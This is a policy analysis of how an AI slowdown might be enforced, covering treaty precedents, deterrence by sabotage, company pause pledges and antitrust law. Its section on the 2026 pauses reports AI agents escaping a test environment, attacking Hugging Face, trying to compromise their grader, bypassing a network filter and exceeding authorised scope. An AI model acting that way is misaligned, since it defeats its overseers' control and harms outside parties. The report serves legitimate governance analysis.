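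The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much Mueller's advice to make rewards continuous could matter. A reward worth 1 per period that stops when other states respond to a breach would give those states eight periods to respond instead of six. If they paid the same reward in full at the start, they would still have only six, because a cheater would keep the money.

These offers would appeal most to countries far from the frontier, which are not racing. China would probably want chips most, and chips are among the riskiest things to give it. Renting it computing power at inspected sites would be safer for the United States, but the export rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve, so Washington has more to bargain with now than it is likely to have in five years.

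### North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that their samples didn't match its account of how much plutonium it had made. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

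The freeze lasted eight years, although the reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. In late 2002 the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment, and America's partners agreed to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days' notice in 1993.

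The IAEA's board judged that North Korea was in breach and reported it to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until 14 October 2006, three years and eight months after the report and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The sanctions later became severe, but North Korea now has perhaps 50 warheads. The 1994 deal, despite its faults, limited North Korea's plutonium more than the sanctions did.

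### The end of the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the INF Treaty of 1987 to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. No independent body judged compliance. In July 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials believed the tests had begun around 2008. Russia denied the accusation and made its own, and meetings of the treaty's joint commission did not resolve the dispute.

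The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, five years after the public accusation. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. The response removed the American disadvantage but did not make Russia give up its missile.

The case is a useful guide to a US-Chinese agreement on AI, which would also depend on two powerful states judging each other. It also shows how a country outside a two-party treaty can weaken it. President Trump complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. If only Washington and Beijing limited frontier AI, either could make the same complaint about a third country.

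### Syria and the chemical weapons inspectors

In Syria, the threat of force worked best at the start. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan that the United States and Russia worked out, and within a year it had handed over its declared stockpile.

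Punishing later breaches was much harder. After another sarin attack in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government that October, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators published their first findings, on attacks in March 2017, in April 2020. A year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

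Majority voting therefore let the OPCW get around a Russian veto, but the penalty took four years and was mild. The missile strike came quickly but did not stop chemical attacks either. Inspectors got much better cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. A deal to resume inspections, signed in Cairo on 9 September, lasted ten weeks. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* gives the agency's chronology of these events in Persian.

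Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran on 27 September 2025. But the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding and after a second war had begun that February. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the UN experts who monitor the sanctions. When the Council met on the referral in late October, Russia called the meeting illegal (Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026)).

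The military response was very fast and did great damage. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild the facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). But nobody outside Iran can now confirm where its most dangerous material is. The IAEA said in a 13 November report that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

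The missing 440 kg of enriched uranium contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect such a loss within a month, but it has been unable to track this stock for about 18 months.

Four Western governments say that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement, while Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only once the attacks and threats have ended (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). Using force against a suspected AI violation could create the same deadlock.

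### When the violator has a veto

Permanent members of the Security Council have used their veto, or the threat of it, to shield North Korea, Syria and Iran. Under an AI agreement, the United States or China could use it to shield itself, as Russia did in February 2022 when it vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly debates such vetoes, as it did over Iran on 1 October 2026 (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)), but it cannot overturn them.

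The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem with a clause known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would therefore let the sanctions return. The three European governments in the deal used this clause in 2025.

Even automatic penalties can be disputed and go unmonitored. Russia maintains that the return of UN sanctions on Iran was illegal. The Security Council had authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions but never approved its members, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The sanctions are therefore legally in force, with no independent panel to report violations.

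The United States and China might accept a narrower version of snapback, in which a breach automatically cut off any chips, computing power or payments the violator was receiving. This would not require a Council decision, because the supplier could stop providing them itself.

### How fast a state could break out

The formal responses in these four cases took months or years, but an AI breakout could take weeks. Suppose a state had a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, used them lawfully under inspection, and then expelled the inspectors. At the working speed assumed in the previous section, the chips would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days. To give other states a year to respond, an agreement would have to limit the state to about 80,000 chips. If training became three times as efficient over the following year, that limit would have to fall to about 26,000.

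This calculation covers only the main training run. Data preparation, further training and testing would add time, though a state could do some of that work before leaving the agreement. The resulting model might also not give it a decisive advantage. Still, a notice period like the NPT's three months would offer little protection unless inspectors stayed and large training runs remained impossible until the period ended.

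Chip export controls would work too slowly against such a breakout, because they don't affect the chips a country already has. They are more useful beforehand, to limit how many chips it acquires. Broader trade sanctions also take time to hurt, and sanctions on the United States or China would hurt everyone else too.

Retaliation in kind would be much faster. A government with idle chips and trained staff could start its own large training run within days, so it would lose little more than the time it took to discover the cheating. It could also match the size of the violation instead of abandoning every limit, which would leave both sides an agreement to return to. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, a second forbidden run would add to the danger.

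### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes stopping the forbidden training run itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance has reason to fear that the rival could succeed and dominate it, or lose control of the AI and harm everyone. The state will therefore sabotage the project, and since the rival can foresee this, it should not make the attempt.

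Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks include covert tampering with a training run, cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and missile strikes on data centres. They believe the superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not they say so. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining what would trigger each kind of attack, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections to show that projects are harmless. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond. Wang took this position two months after he had paid for an advertisement telling Trump to win the AI war.

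Critics object that the trigger is unclear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and governments may disagree about when a project has become a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply, reasonably, that nuclear deterrence has worked despite ambiguity, and that governments can clarify the limits by talking to each other. They consider AI that carries out AI research by itself the main danger point, but AI can take over research one task at a time, so even this threshold leaves a lot of room for argument. An ordinary software failure could also look like sabotage and lead to retaliation against a state that had done nothing.

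Another objection is that sabotage may not work, particularly if a rival spreads a project across many sites. If training continues efficiently across the surviving sites, destroying half of them would extend a 100-day run to at most 200 days. An attacker would have to disable 90 per cent at the start to extend it to 1,000 days. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

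The reply is that frontier projects need so many chips, so much power and so many staff that spies can find them, and that a saboteur can strike repeatedly. This is a good answer for today's largest projects, but it will weaken if better algorithms let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run.

The most worrying objection is that the strategy rewards acting early. A state that expects a rival's project to become harder to stop has a reason to attack before it is sure. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a winner-takes-all prize also pressures each side to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that governments can begin with covert, limited sabotage rather than missiles. But the target might not know that an attack was meant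 to be limited. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The threat to attack a rival's data centres has only partial support in history. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about joint action. They decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. China now has nuclear weapons, so attacking its data centres would be far more dangerous.

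Deterrence by sabotage works better as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one. An agreement could set the limit in advance and provide evidence that a state had crossed it, and sabotage would be a penalty that no veto could block. Without an agreement, each government would decide alone when its rival had gone too far, and both would have more reason to hide their projects. The threat of sabotage also makes inspections harder to accept, because a register of data centres could serve as a list of targets. The United States and China could lower that risk by agreeing not to attack data centres that stay within the limits, and to respond to any suspected breach with an urgent inspection first.

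## Whether companies can agree to slow down together

Arms control treaties bind states, which then have to pass national laws to make their companies comply, and this can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998, and the detailed rules for chemical firms came at the end of 1999. An AI treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The executive branch can act much faster where Congress has already given it the power, and the chip export rule took effect within three days, but a cap on training runs would probably need a new law.

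Companies could slow down sooner by agreeing among themselves. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that companies should also set voluntary standards together, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. The table lists the main commitments so far.

| Commitment | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | Position by December 2026 |
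|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Anthropic | Stop development if it lacks adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter (July 2026) | Nobody | It asks the US government to support tools for slowing down | Nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own word | Give outsiders access like an employee's | The evaluators | A team has worked inside Anthropic since October |
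| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | No legal force and no common auditor |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

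Anthropic cited competition as its reason. In the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

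In both of the games described earlier, holding back while a rival races gives the lowest payoff, so an unconditional promise to pause is hard to keep. A conditional promise can work in the assurance game if each company says it will pause when the others do. Under Anthropic's new condition, by contrast, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the promise lapses when the race is close, which is when cutting safety is most tempting. If two companies had this policy and similar models, neither would pause.

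### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer after an accident. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

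The next table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its details about the events of September come from the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Company | What came before | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
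| OpenAI | The same attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | On 20 September an agent got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in extra safeguards |
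| OpenAI | In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | No new date |

The Associated Press gives a different reason for the September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Each of these pauses followed a company's trouble with its own models, and none appears to have been a response to a rival's pause. Other companies kept releasing models. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta both did so in August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident. Releases are weak evidence about the pace of training, because most training happens before a release and a company can slow down internally without outsiders noticing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the summer pause doesn't seem to have held up its products for long.

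The pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop alone without falling too far behind, since OpenAI stopped part of its work for weeks without waiting for anyone else. But a company loses little of its lead in a few weeks, and one that has just lost control of its agents has legal and commercial reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The pauses therefore do not show that OpenAI would hold back for a year because Anthropic had promised to do the same.

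### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures at launch in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger thezvi reported 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

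The letter calls for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. It may still have built a little trust between the companies. Each learned that senior people at its rivals want the option of slowing down, although signing a letter is easy.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and said that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, so he believes that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly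 reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

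Amodei committed Anthropic only to step 1. Altman agreed with the plan the same day and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed the plan too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

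Musk's version could make an agreement harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can break down if companies learn of each other's progress too late. If companies withheld new models but continued their research, they would know less about each other's progress, and any of them could build a large lead in private. Withholding a model reduces the danger of public misuse, but not the danger of agents escaping during internal tests.

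### Outside evaluators in the companies

Anthropic has acted on its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing the redacted text.

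Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Each company also chooses its own evaluators. To guard against bias, Anthropic's evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it for money.

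In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the two companies' promises were excellent but that neither company had delivered full employee-like access. He thought they had underestimated how expensive it is to let outsiders work around their intellectual property.

METR assesses risks and safety practices, and companies have not agreed on a limit to the pace of development that it could check. But a pact to slow down would need a very similar arrangement. An evaluator with access to several companies could report cheating quickly without revealing how close the companies were to each other. The evaluator would have to see how much computing power each company used for training, and Anthropic considers information about its compute too commercially sensitive to publish.

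### The White House accord

Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the 29 September accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page text describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that tests whether the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

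President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company can hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one. Rivals would then learn little from an auditor's report about whether a company was cutting back on safety.

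None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The part most relevant to a slowdown is a promise to meet regularly and develop common standards, which could later become law. The meetings have the president's approval, but that does not protect the companies from competition law if they use them to agree on a slower pace.

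### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies could verify it. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could see such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

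An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition is itself harmful. The argument for pacing AI relies heavily on that claim, since its supporters think competition makes companies take too many risks.

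*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) recalls that in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Competition would have given the public cleaner cars. Authorities therefore have some reason to be wary when rivals privately discuss the technical quality of their products, even if the rivals are AI companies that say they want to make their products safer.

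On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, but argue that the four have agreed to do so together, which would give customers fewer improvements for the same price. Their evidence includes the employees' letter and the executives' public replies to Amodei. This looks thin, because supporting a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But successful plaintiffs in competition cases can recover three times their losses, so even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to each other.

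### Possible ways around the problem

Companies disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broader exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. Lehane is probably right about safety talks, but his statement does not settle whether companies may agree to delay training.

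Several existing routes cover part of the ground:

- Sharing technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that companies could generally share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for AI, but notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.
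- Joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research projects a hearing under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the authorities. Its protection mostly does not extend to rules that restrict the partners' separate research, which is what a slowdown would do.
- A supporting restriction. Courts are more lenient towards a restraint that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. If companies set up a shared safety test, a promise not to release a model until it passes would be easier to defend than a promise to train nothing larger for six months.
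- A business review. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing.
- A law. Congress could exempt a slowdown agreement or impose the limit itself. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1961, rivals have also been free to lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition.

In 2026, Stanley Woodward, who heads the U.S. Justice Department's Antitrust Division, informally suggested that existing law already allowed companies to coordinate on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that genuine safety work needed no exemption. The department was reportedly considering new formal guidance but apparently had issued none by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a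 debate over whether companies still needed it.

Legislation would solve more of the problem than guidance. A company can obey a legal speed limit without agreeing on anything with its rivals, and the limit also binds companies that never volunteered to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

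Writing such a law would be difficult. Thezvi points out that a company determined to evade it could write a risk report that met every formal requirement and revealed little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. A speed limit would also need a measurable definition, and a fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

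### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued in August that a regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune (2026)). Trump also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The objection about China is stronger against a pact among American companies than against a treaty, because China would not be part of the pact.

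If Chinese companies keep their present pace, American companies lose a month of their lead for every month they delay. With a nine-month lead, for example, American companies that took an extra year to reach some dangerous capability would get there three months after Chinese companies. To slow down for the year or two that Amodei wants without falling behind, American companies would need a lead longer than the slowdown, or some way to slow China down as well.

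Amodei proposes to slow China down by restricting chips and chip-making equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat even without these measures, since some of them train on the outputs of American models and would have less to learn from. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough that the objection about Chinese competition matters little.

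This reply makes step 3 of Amodei's plan harder. A government has little reason to see a rival's slowdown as restraint while that rival is tightening a blockade on chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers". In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the US-China incident channel but keeps export controls as a condition of any international coordination. He also says that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

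### Whether restraint favours the leading companies

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time, because both could protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver, and the French company Mistral made a similar complaint. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks.

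Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the point made by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition can push companies to take risks. But Karpf does not think Amodei should decide how fast everyone goes, because Anthropic is ahead in that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The suspicion is stronger for some kinds of restraint than for others. Licences and audits cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one, unless the rules exempt it. A limit on how fast the frontier advances restricts the leader most, because companies behind it can keep catching up until they reach the limit. It would protect the leader only from being overtaken. Measures against distillation directly hinder smaller companies that learn from the leaders' models.

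Amodei's second essay contains some evidence against the charge. Large AI companies have often asked for federal law to override state rules, but he wants states to remain free to be stricter in most areas, and he wants companies that comply with a new law to remain open to liability for harm. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". These positions would cost Anthropic money if Congress adopted them, and they bring him close to Karpf's view that the public should set the rules. But under a private pact, the leading companies could still choose a limit that allowed everything they already planned to do.
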